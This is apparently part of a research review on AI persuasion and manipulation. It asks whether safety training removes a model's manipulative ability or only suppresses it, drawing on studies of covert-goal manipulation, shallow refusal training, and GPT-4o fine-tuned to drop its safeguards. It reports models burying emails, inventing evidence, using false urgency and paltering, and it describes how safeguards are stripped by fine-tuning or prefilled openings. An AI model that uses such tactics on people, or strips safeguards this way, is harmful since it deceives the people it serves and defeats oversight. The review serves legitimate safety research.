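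A model's restraint in one setting is also a poor guide to its restraint in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models in 13,590 simulated scenarios across six settings. In one setting, the model sorted a user's email with instructions that gave it a reason to bury messages on a certain subject. The Claude model almost never buried them, even when its instructions permitted manipulation, while four of the other five often did. But when the task was to defend a false claim in a debate, answer a buyer's questions about a product or rate candidates for a committee, Claude's restraint was in the middle of the group.

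The researchers compared how the models ranked in each pair of settings, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the ten pairs formed by the first five settings, it averaged 0.055. This average is imprecise because it comes from only six models. When rankings of n models are unrelated, the correlation has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.45 for six models. Averaging ten pairs reduces this error somewhat, but every pair involves the same six models. Rankings were also only weakly related in the nine tests with fifteen models. The correlation averaged 0.25 among the reliable tests, and there was none among the five most advanced models.

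What pushed models towards manipulation also depended on the setting. Instructions and rewards mattered most when models could gain by misstating what they would do or by acting against the user. When they had to misrepresent facts, the difficulty of the task mattered most, so a seller's answers became less honest as the product got worse. Zaman and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the email task would follow the first pattern, and it did.

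### Can developers train restraint in?

Kowal and colleagues conclude from their follow-up that cutting persuasion on extreme topics to nearly zero is technically feasible, since OpenAI and Anthropic have done it, and that Gemini 3 Pro's results reflect a lack of effort rather than a technical limit. This is a strong argument. Within about a year and a half, OpenAI's models went from arguing for extreme acts most of the time to hardly ever doing so, and Anthropic's went from about 30 percent with Claude Opus 4 to almost none with Claude Opus 4.5. These improvements are unlikely to be accidental.

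However, the argument does not show that restraint is a solved problem. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 percent of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to undermine human control of AI, up from roughly zero for earlier models. GPT-5.2 refused far more often in the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, but this may reflect a change in the model, the instructions or both. The test's code has also been public since 2025, so a developer could train a model on similar conversations and improve its score without making it more restrained elsewhere.

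If developers have to build restraint topic by topic and setting by setting, we should expect great improvement where they have worked on it and large gaps where they haven't. A low score also doesn't measure how well the restraint would survive further training. The fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o lost nearly all of its restraint on this same test, but GPT-4o started with much less restraint than GPT-5.1 has.

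### Manipulative tactics and their effect on people

All the results so far come from transcripts, and most involve no human listener. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both the methods Gemini 3 Pro used and their effect on participants. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants debated a real policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

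The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One group talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and was told to use particular manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was not told about those tactics and was instructed not to deceive or invent information. The third group, the control, read cards that favoured one side.

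Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the persuading model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the covert goal. These percentages are rough, because the rating model was about 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent on difficult ones. It rated both groups of conversations in the same way, so the large difference between them is probably real.

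The effect on people was much more similar. For participants who started out opposed to the model's goal, the table gives the share who changed sides. For those who started out neutral or in favour, it gives the share who moved at least halfway to full agreement. The percentages are calculated from the study's published counts and odds ratios.

| Outcome | Read the cards | Model with covert goal only | Model told to manipulate |
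|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view became stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: view became stronger | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: view became stronger | 58% | 50% | 59% |

On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove they were equally effective. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference in the share of people who changed sides runs from 3 points lower with the manipulative version to 10 points higher. The manipulative version used manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but this made it at most modestly more persuasive.

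The results for finance and health are more mixed. In finance, the manipulative version was significantly better than the version with only a covert goal at strengthening existing views, and about equally good at changing them. In health, the manipulative version did better on both measures. It was also better than the cards at changing people's minds, while the version with only a covert goal was no better than the cards at changing minds and significantly worse at strengthening views.

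The health cards were written as reviews by other users and were more persuasive than the cards in the other two domains, which may explain much of the health results. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, and the researchers suspect that its medical safety training made it duller to talk to. They counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the extra influence in finance and health came from manipulation or from another effect of the instructions.

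The model's effect on behaviour was weaker. On policy, people who talked to either version were more likely to sign a petition than those who read the cards, but not significantly more likely to donate. In finance, about 60 percent of those who talked to the model put some of a small bonus into their chosen strategy, compared with 52 percent of the control group. In health, neither version significantly changed what people did. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

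Some tactics may even make the model less persuasive. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to cast doubt on other sources were associated with more. Fear and guilt were among the model's most frequent tactics, which could explain why more manipulation produced so little extra influence. It could also be that the model used fear and guilt when a person was already resisting.

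Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most outcomes. For instance, they were more willing to spend money or commit to an action on policy and health, though fewer of them became firmer in their views. These comparisons pool all of a country's participants, including those who only read the cards, so they may reflect differences between the participants rather than in how much the model influenced them.

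In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, an article about the study, King (2026) writes that behaviour in a controlled experiment doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and that Google tests terrorism and child safety separately. We therefore can't infer from the study how persuasive Gemini 3 Pro would be on the topics where it showed so little restraint.

### More willing, but more effective?

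Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a smaller experiment with 610 people. The newer model used manipulative tactics more often, both when told to persuade and when told only to help someone reach a decision. The two models' effects on people did not differ significantly, and Google DeepMind reports no evidence that the additional manipulation made the newer model more effective.

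Kowal and colleagues object that the experiment was too small to be very reassuring. On one measure, the odds that a person would change sides were more than twice as high with the new model as with the old one, but the margins of error were so wide that the difference wasn't statistically significant. They think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro is both more willing to persuade and better at it.

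They are right about the size of the experiment, but the same wide margins of error make their explanation little more than a guess. The larger study's policy results count somewhat against that explanation, because a big increase in manipulative tactics made little difference to how many people changed their minds. However, that study tested only Gemini 3 Pro, and a new model can become more persuasive for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

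## Why would safety training leave the ability in place?

Safety training changes which replies a model is likely to give. The usual training objective doesn't require the model to lose the ability to write the other replies, and it penalises changes that don't earn a higher reward. Experiments on refusal are mostly consistent with this. Manipulation could plausibly work the same way, but the evidence for that is indirect.

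### What the training objective rewards

When developers train a model with a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Without it, the model can drift into strange text that happens to score well. For each request x, training tries to maximise:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is a reply, r(x, y) is its reward, and the average runs over the replies that the model writes. π is the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers x with y. π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models are. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the replies that π writes, and it is zero only when both models give every reply the same probability. β sets the price of moving away. The best possible solution is:

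π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of a reply is its old probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all replies, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derive this new distribution, π*, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), mainly by rewriting the objective as β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where π is the model being trained. Training can't change the first term, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

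As an illustration, suppose a customer is hesitating and the starting model has only two possible replies. One invents a deadline and has a probability of 0.20. The other is honest and has a probability of 0.80. The reward for the invented deadline is lower by 3β, and exp(−3) is about 0.050, so its new probability is:

(0.20 × 0.050) / (0.20 × 0.050 + 0.80) ≈ 0.012

Training has reduced the manipulative reply, which invents a deadline, from one in five replies to about one in 81. Over 100 conversations, it would still have a 71 percent chance of appearing at least once. If someone then trains the model again with a reward that favours this reply by 3β, its probability returns to one in five. Each round of training multiplies the odds by exp(reward difference/β), so no finite reward can reduce them to zero.

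Under the formula, if a clumsy manipulative reply and a skilful one earn the same low reward, training makes both rarer by the same factor, so their likelihood relative to each other doesn't change. Training would make the model worse at manipulation only if the reward model scored skilful attempts lower than clumsy ones.

Real training does not fully reach this ideal solution. A model also produces all its replies from the same weights, so training on one reply can change others. This makes reversing the training messier than in the example. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained models out of safe behaviour and back into it. Some models were harder to change than others, and earlier rounds of training still affected later behaviour.

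### Restraint in the first few words

Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of a harmful reply h is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of everything after it:

π(h|x) = π(h₁|x) × π(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can therefore make the whole reply improbable by reducing only the first factor. The solution above favours this when every continuation of a harmful opening earns the same low reward, because the best model then continues that opening exactly as the starting model would.

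Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that developers' safety training had largely taken this shortcut. They compared the base and finished versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma token by token on harmful replies, and the versions differed most in the first few tokens and much less afterwards. The finished models opened their replies to harmful requests with one or two stock phrases about 96 percent of the time.

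The base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69 and 85 percent of harmful requests, respectively. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening words of a refusal, the rates fell to between 1 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. Conversely, once a reply had begun harmfully, the safety-trained version of Llama 2 continued it harmfully more than half the time. Qi and colleagues point out that a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful opening during training, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

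Llama 2 and the first Gemma are old models, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of them, including gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. gpt-oss refused nearly all harmful requests when it started its own reply, but fewer than 10 percent when the reply was started for it with a short harmful opening. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer openings, but its refusal rate also fell below 25 percent as the opening grew. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, citing Qi and colleagues, though its own training design spreads the change over a longer stretch of text. The newest commercial models are hard to measure in a comparable way because outsiders have no access to the base versions.

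Zhang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier reading the open models' internal activity could tell harmful replies from harmless ones with more than 99.5 percent accuracy. It kept working 2,500 tokens into a reply, even for a DeepSeek model that rarely refused. To get a clear reading, the researchers had to insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. When they inserted that marker in the middle of a harmful reply, Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing more than 95 percent of the time. These results complicate the word "shallow", because deep into a reply the models still carry the information that it is harmful, but they seldom act on it unless something prompts them to.

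It is less certain why the training is concentrated at the start of a reply. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute this to how predictable a refusal becomes. After an opening apology, even a base model predicts the rest of the refusal, and training on a token that the model already predicts well changes the model little. They prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction, which governs how much training can change it, stays below C · √(2ε), where C is a constant. At a probability of 0.99, the limit is about 0.14C. In the two Llama models they measured, however, later tokens had probabilities closer to 0.5, where the limit rises to C and rules nothing out. The measurements therefore support a milder version of the theory than the theorem does. *Rethinking Deep Alignment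 Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a second explanation, that early tokens receive more of the training signal under any training method because they influence every later prediction.

Models that reason before they answer fit the pattern less well. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that several of them showed internal signs of refusal early in their reasoning, but these signs dropped sharply just before the answer, so restraint in those models fails late.

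### A wrapper around the ability

A model that starts its reply differently may also have changed internally. To find out, researchers have to look for the suppressed ability itself, which is easier in small models whose training they control completely. Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied such models in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) and concluded that fine-tuning usually adds what they call a wrapper. If C is an ability from pre-training and g is a small transformation of its output, the fine-tuned model computes g(C(x)) for an input x, so C remains in the model.

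In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to count certain letters in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. The model stopped doing the original task. After gentle fine-tuning, switching off just 5 to 15 of the model's neurons brought the original counting back.

Another experiment used models that write children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. They also trained a control model whose pre-training had contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the method that suppressed twists best, which they ran at two strengths.

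| Steps of training to write twists | Learned twists, then suppressed them | Never learned twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% in both versions | 12% |
| 30 | 44% and 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

At the start, the number of twists in their stories did not distinguish these models from the control. The effect of their earlier training appeared only after the researchers trained them further. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 16 stories, so the gap at 30 steps may amount to only two to four stories. The models' prediction error is firmer evidence. It fell quickly in the models that had once learned twists, to a level the comparison models never reached.

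These models are tiny, and a plot twist is simple to suppress. Heavier fine-tuning also altered the original ability in some of the experiments, so fine-tuning often produces a wrapper, but not always. Companies rarely publish enough about their safety training to show how heavy it is by this standard. In larger models, researchers have traced refusal to a simple feature of the model's internal activity, which suggests that refusal, at least, is compact. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, found that this feature still works when they carry it over to fine-tuned copies.

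### Drifting back towards pre-training

The wrapper account explains how an ability can survive but not why restraint should be the part that gives way. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that the imbalance comes from the amount of data behind each. They measure how well a model fits a dataset by how far it could compress it, since a good predictor of text is also a good compressor. Their theory predicts that after a small disturbance:

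(size of dataset) × (change in the model's fit to it) ≈ constant

They compare this to springs in a row, where the stiffest spring stretches least. If a model had ten thousand times as much pre-training data as safety data, a little further training would disturb its fit to the safety data ten thousand times as much as its fit to the pre-training data. The theory assumes the model learned all the data together, but real models learn in stages, so the exact ratio is less reliable than the prediction that the fit to the safety data is disturbed more.

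The experiments agree with the theory on the direction of the effect. The researchers gave Llama 2 and a small Gemma model different amounts of training towards safe replies, then a little training towards unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training lost their safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, as the theory predicts for a model that has nearly returned to its pre-trained behaviour. The initial decline was also faster in larger models (tested on three Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pre-training data.

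In a separate test, the researchers saved copies of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's replies produced a lower error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. They interpreted this as a tendency to return towards the pre-trained state. Another possible explanation is that the earlier copies' replies were easier to predict.

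All of these models had 13 billion weights or fewer, and because of the cost, Ji and colleagues did not follow any of them through its whole training. Nobody can extrapolate the trend with size from three small models to the leading ones, especially as developers now put far more effort into post-training. If the trend did continue, the leading models would lose their restraint faster than the ones in the experiments.

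Drift also stops once the model is back to its pre-trained behaviour. In the worked example, it would return the probability of the invented deadline to 0.20, not to 1. The fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o that argued for human trafficking every time had probably gone well beyond its pre-trained behaviour, because its new training examples pushed it there. Drift better explains restraint that weakens by accident.

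### Why persuasion is hard to take out

Developers could try to remove the ability to manipulate as well as the willingness. This makes sense for some dangerous abilities. Few people need to know how to produce a nerve agent, for example, so a developer can filter that knowledge out of the pre-training data and lose little. Persuasion is different because useful work depends on the same skills.

A good tutor works out what a pupil believes, finds an example that will change the pupil's mind and answers objections before they come up. Nurses use much the same skills to persuade patients to keep taking blood-pressure tablets, and fraudsters use them to deceive people on the telephone. A model that lost these skills would be a poor teacher and adviser. Developers reward models for clear explanations and well-chosen arguments, so post-training is likely to strengthen these skills while discouraging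 their misuse.

Honest and deceptive persuasion often use the same words. "This offer ends tonight" is useful information if the offer does end tonight, and false urgency if it doesn't. No training could remove the ability to write the false version and keep the true one, since they are the same sentence. A developer can train the model to check whether the sentence is true before using it, which is a form of restraint.

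The policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied support the same conclusion. Extra manipulation added little to the model's influence there, so most of that influence must have come from something other than the tactics they counted. If a developer somehow removed a model's ability to appeal to guilt and make false promises, the model would probably keep most of its persuasive ability.

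Persuasion also does not seem to sit in one place inside a model. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) altered models' internal activity to make them more supportive in emotional conversations or better at negotiating. The two changes had to be made in different layers and at different points in the text, which suggests that developers cannot remove persuasive ability by disabling one part of a model.

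Losing some skills would matter less. Inventing a convincing source for a false claim has few honest uses, mainly in work such as writing novels and investigating fraud. Claude Fable 5.1's low scores for manipulation came largely from refusals, so they are very little evidence of what the model could do, and they don't prove that a developer can remove the ability to manipulate while keeping honest persuasion.

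### Is restraint from manipulation stored in the same way?

Most of the evidence on depth, wrappers and drift concerns dangerous requests, or tasks even further from manipulation, such as counting letters. Refusing a dangerous request is a single decision that usually shows in the first sentence, but avoiding manipulation often involves no refusal. A model that sells a phone without inventing a deadline has accepted the task and done it honestly, and its pitch may open with the same words as a manipulative one. A change confined to the first few tokens could not keep the pitch honest throughout the conversation.

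Honest selling may be closer to a trait of character than to a decision, but that doesn't make it harder to change, since traits appear easy to shift from inside a model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared instructions with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. Steering scored 90.8 for producing personality traits, against 87.9 for instructions to a Llama model, and it also matched or beat instructions at producing misaligned behaviour. It did far worse at imitating public figures, with 51.4 against 89.1, probably because imitation depends on knowledge that steering can't supply.

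If manipulativeness behaves like a trait, a small change could bring it back even though the restraint extends beyond the opening words of a response. The results for persuasion itself are mixed. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), steering a small Qwen model towards malicious traits did not make it attempt the most harmful kind of persuasion, but fine-tuning it on a malicious persona did.

A better test would borrow the design of the story experiment. Researchers would make two copies of a pre-trained model, teaching one to refuse manipulative tasks and the other to accept them but argue honestly. They would pre-train a third model, the control, on data with as little manipulative text as possible. All three would then get the same further training towards a mild form of manipulation on harmless subjects, such as false urgency about a trivia answer. At intervals, the researchers would count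 each model's manipulative tactics and measure how much it changed real people's views, compared with a control group of people.

The models needn't be large, since a Llama model with 8 billion weights shifted people's opinions by about 6 points in the 2025 experiments. Recruiting participants would cost more. If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two models would take about 1,600 people per model.

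If both copies became fully persuasive manipulators as soon as they began to try, and long before the control did, that would suggest safety training had left the ability in place. If their attempts were weak at first and improved with practice, safety training had probably done some damage that the further training was repairing. If the copy trained to argue honestly resisted the further training much longer than the one trained to refuse, its kind of restraint would be more durable, and developers would have a reason to prefer it. If the control caught up as fast as the other two, manipulation would require little beyond the skills of honest persuasion, and a developer could not remove the ability without damaging those skills.

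## What happens to persuasion when safeguards are deliberately trained away?

Fine-tuning that removed GPT-4o's safeguards made it willing to argue for almost anything, but had no detectable effect on how much it changed people's beliefs. A small Llama model did become more persuasive when researchers trained it on persuasive arguments. That experiment can't show whether the model learned a new ability or recovered one it had lost.

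### GPT-4o's refusals before and after

Kowal and colleagues removed GPT-4o's restraint by adversarial fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, then compared this copy with the original in simulated conversations about five kinds of extreme topic. The table shows the share of replies that argued for the harmful act and the share that refused; the rest did neither.

| Topic | Original argued | Original refused | Altered copy argued | Altered copy refused |
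|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 83% | 16% | 100% | 0% |
| Human trafficking | 67% | 32% | 100% | 0% |
| Mass murder | 48% | 38% | 93% | 2% |
| Sexual assault of minors | 54% | 39% | 99% | 0% |
| Torture | 91% | 9% | 100% | 0% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated GPT-4o's refusals, but the average share of replies that argued for the harmful act rose only from 69 to 98 percent because the original model already argued for it in most replies. If an attempt to persuade shifts a listener's belief by e points, a refusal leaves it unchanged, and the model makes an attempt in a share w of its conversations, its average effect is w · e. With e unchanged, fine-tuning would have multiplied GPT-4o's average effect by 1.9 on mass murder, where w rose from 48 to 93 percent, and by only 1.1 on torture. A model that originally argued in 1 percent of conversations could become almost a hundred times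 as influential. GPT-4o therefore shows that restraint can be easy to remove, but not how much removing it could increase the influence of a more restrained model.

These figures measure w but not e. The same team argues in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) that even a low success rate could do serious harm when the subject is violent crime, so attempts are worth counting by themselves. That is reasonable, but fine-tuning could also lower e. Kowal and colleagues warn that removing refusals this way can change a model's style and quality so much that it argues for anything, but badly. They adjusted their procedure to prevent this and report that their fine-tuned copy stayed about as persuasive as the original.

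OpenAI is now closing the fine-tuning service they used, though this does not affect open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products the company is retiring, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned copies will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

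### The altered model in front of people

Costello and colleagues measured persuasion about conspiracy theories in real people. One of their experiments used the standard GPT-4o. Another used a copy that FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the Attempt to Persuade Eval, had fine-tuned to refuse as little as possible.

American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. The researchers randomly assigned them to a conversation in which the model argued for the theory or against it, then asked them to rate their belief again. The model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence on either side. Conversations typically lasted five to six minutes. An automated fact-check later rated 91 percent of the chosen theories as false and 2 percent as true.

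| | Altered GPT-4o | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 |
| Promoted the theory when told to | 97% | 97% |
| Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change in belief when the model argued against it | −12.1 | −12.9 |
| False claims when arguing for | 26.5% | 22.8% |
| False claims when arguing against | 11.8% | 4.5% |
| Model's words per conversation | about 820 | about 1,250 |

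The standard GPT-4o was almost always willing to promote conspiracy theories, so removing its safeguards didn't make it more willing. This makes the comparison a more useful test of persuasive ability, because any difference in belief change has to come from what the models wrote or from who took part, rather than from one model refusing more often.

The altered copy of GPT-4o moved people 1.7 points further than the original when promoting a conspiracy theory (95 percent interval −0.4 to 3.9) and 0.7 points less when arguing against one (3.7 points less to 2.2 points more). Neither difference is statistically significant. The first interval almost rules out that fine-tuning made GPT-4o worse at promoting conspiracy theories, but it is consistent with an improvement of up to a third. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1.7 points would require about 1,500 people per model, and these two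 groups had about 550 and 400.

There was also no control group. The researchers left it out because earlier experiments of the same kind had found almost no change among people who discussed an unrelated subject with an AI. The two directions of argument offer a partial check. If everyone's belief drifted by d points for some other reason, a model that pushes people up by P and down by Q would produce these changes:

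argued for: P + d

argued against: −Q + d

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the drift and leaves P + Q, which is 25.7 points for the altered copy and 24.8 for the standard model. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in favour of the standard model to 5 in favour of the altered copy.

The researchers recruited participants for the two experiments separately and compared the models only after seeing the results. The groups were similar in age, sex and ethnicity, with an average age of 59 in both, but randomly assigning people to the two models would have provided stronger evidence.

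After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote a third less but made about as many checkable claims about the theory, 12.9 per conversation compared with 12.6 for the original model. If factual claims account for much of the persuasion, as the large political experiments suggest, this could explain why the shorter conversations were as persuasive.

The copy made a larger share of false claims than the standard GPT-4o, even when it was arguing for the truth. Training away the safeguards may have damaged some of its knowledge, or it may have made the copy readier to use its permission to invent evidence, which would be a loss of restraint rather than ability. Instructing both models to tell the truth would help separate these explanations, but the researchers gave that instruction only to the standard GPT-4o.

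These experiments are about as close as researchers have come to measuring harmful persuasion on people. MIT's ethics committee classed them as exempt from full review. Participants knew in advance that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone who heard a case for a conspiracy theory then talked to another AI, which corrected the false claims. Among those who had talked to the altered copy, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. It is much harder to arrange an immediate correction when someone meets false claims in everyday life.

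The results don't transfer easily to the extreme topics. These participants began near the middle and had chosen a theory they found partly plausible, while the simulated users in the Attempt to Persuade Eval began firmly opposed. Someone who is unsure about the moon landing is probably much easier to persuade than someone who is sure that torture is wrong.

### Restraint that argues back

The formula w · e assumes that a model without an attempt has no effect. In the conspiracy experiments, a model that declined to promote a theory often argued against it and changed minds in that direction. If n is the average effect when the model makes no attempt, the formula becomes:

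average effect = w · e + (1 − w) · n

Costello and colleagues gave 818 other people a standard GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Told to promote a conspiracy theory, it did so in 85.2 percent of conversations. In the others, belief fell by 14.4 points. The overall effect was a rise of 4.55 points, so the effect of an actual attempt must have been:

e = (4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8

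This is about two thirds of the standard model's 11.9 points, close to the 64 percent that the researchers calculated directly. The instruction therefore made the model less willing to try and less persuasive when it did. It did not make the model worse at arguing against conspiracy theories.

The remaining 7.8 points came mostly from accurate statements. Only 5.9 percent of the model's claims in favour of the theories were false, but it could still select suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them harmless. Deceiving people with true statements in this way is called paltering, and it is a form of manipulation that fact-checking might not catch.

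In a later experiment with 1,272 people, the same team tested four newer models with their normal safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Promoted the theory when told to | Change in belief when told to promote | False claims when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
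| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Unaltered versions of Claude, Grok and Gemini each had a larger effect than the altered GPT-4o. Their conversations were longer and the participants were about twelve years younger on average, so the figures don't show how much more persuasive the newer models are. Still, for conspiracy theories, choosing a different standard model could matter more than removing GPT-4o's safeguards.

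GPT-5.2 was more restrained, refusing outright in 15.6 percent of conversations and arguing against the theory in 62.5 percent. If someone removed that restraint and the altered copy performed like the other three, its average effect would shift by 30 to 37 points. The experiment didn't test this, and GPT-5.2's restraint may be harder to remove than GPT-4o's.

Changes in belief also didn't fully carry over to what people said they would do. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When Claude or Grok promoted a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by about 9 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant for either model. Across all four models, arguing against a theory lowered that share by 24 points. People may want to be more certain of a doubtful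 claim before they support it publicly.

### Training a small model to persuade

The GPT-4o fine-tune was meant to change the model's willingness without changing the quality of its arguments. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* also trained a model to argue better. The researchers started with a publicly available 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 whose refusals had already been weakened. The first fine-tune, on material that was not chosen to teach persuasion, made the model comply with requests it was still refusing. The second used persuasive arguments, and the third trained the model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments.

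The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Everyone read a text on each of ten issues, such as whether the United States should keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after. The models adapted their texts to each reader's age, politics, values and other personal details. The control group read a single sentence that stated the claim without arguing for it.

| Text | Readers | Mean attitude change | Change beyond the control group |
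|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 | |
| Llama after the first fine-tune | 164 | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| Llama after the second fine-tune | 175 | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| Llama after all three rounds | 176 | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 | −0.002 |

The paper does not state the range of its attitude scale, so these figures can't be converted into points out of 100. They can be compared with the spread of individual results. Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by the pooled standard deviation:

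d = (0.178 − 0.103) / 0.254 ≈ 0.30

The second fine-tune therefore added about a third of a standard deviation, a modest gain. The third round added almost nothing.

No participant read anything by the unaltered Llama 3.1, or by the version with weakened refusals that the researchers started from, so the experiment lacks the comparison that matters most for the question of restraint. The published results fit two explanations equally well. If the unaltered model would have scored 0.10, the first fine-tune left its persuasive ability unchanged and the second increased it. If it would have scored 0.18, the first reduced that ability and the second restored it.

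The statistical analysis also has problems. The researchers planned an analysis of covariance, which compares groups while adjusting for people's initial attitudes. This method assumes that initial attitudes relate to attitude change in the same way in every group, that the errors follow a bell curve, and that the errors are equally spread out in each group. The data violated all three assumptions. The first violation is the most informative because it means the benefit of training depended on readers' initial attitudes. The second fine-tune's advantage over the first was 0.146 for people with low initial agreement and only 0.019 for those with high agreement, perhaps because people who already agree have little room to move.

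A follow-up analysis estimates GPT-4's advantage over the neutral sentence at 0.096 to 0.151, depending on the reader's initial attitude. That is hard to reconcile with group averages that differ by only 0.002. The simple averages are safer to rely on because they don't assume that initial attitudes have the same effect in every group, and with more than 150 people per group, departures from a normal distribution matter little. A rough 95 percent interval for the second fine-tune's gain over the first is 0.02 to 0.13.

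The researchers did not preregister the study, which they call an oversight. They say they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, but readers can't check this. The p-value for the second fine-tune is 0.006, and would stay below the usual 0.05 threshold even after a strict correction for testing three hypotheses. The result is probably not due to chance, but the study needs to be repeated with the missing comparison.

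GPT-4's score is another reason for caution, because its personalised arguments did no better than one plain sentence. In much larger experiments, single messages from comparable models moved readers by about 6 points out of 100. The instructions, the personalisation or the texts may have made GPT-4 less persuasive in this study. The study is therefore weak evidence that a small fine-tuned model can beat a leading one. It is better evidence that further training can change how persuasive a small model is.

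### Larger models and dangerous knowledge

How much someone gains by removing a model's safeguards should depend on what the model can do without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured this, though not for persuasion, in ten open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It used multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and counted how often each model complied with requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

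They estimate a model's effective dangerous ability by multiplying the two results:

effective dangerous ability = accuracy × compliance rate

In the Llama family, accuracy in biology rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to 85 percent for the largest, and removing the safeguards left it almost unchanged. Compliance, however, rose from below 5 percent for most of the original models to as much as 95 percent. If compliance rose from 5 to 95 percent at both sizes, the product of accuracy and compliance would increase by 0.50 for the smallest Llama and by 0.77 for the largest. The gap between safeguarded and unsafeguarded models therefore widens with size, although the safeguarded models look about equally harmless.

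The product probably understates how fast the gap grows, because random guessing among four possible answers is right a quarter of the time. After correcting for guessing, the score doubles from about 40 percent for the smallest Llama to 80 percent for the largest. The estimate also assumes that a model that can answer harmless biology questions could help equally well with a weapon, which may be wrong. It covers only two model families, whose safeguards were not designed to resist fine-tuning.

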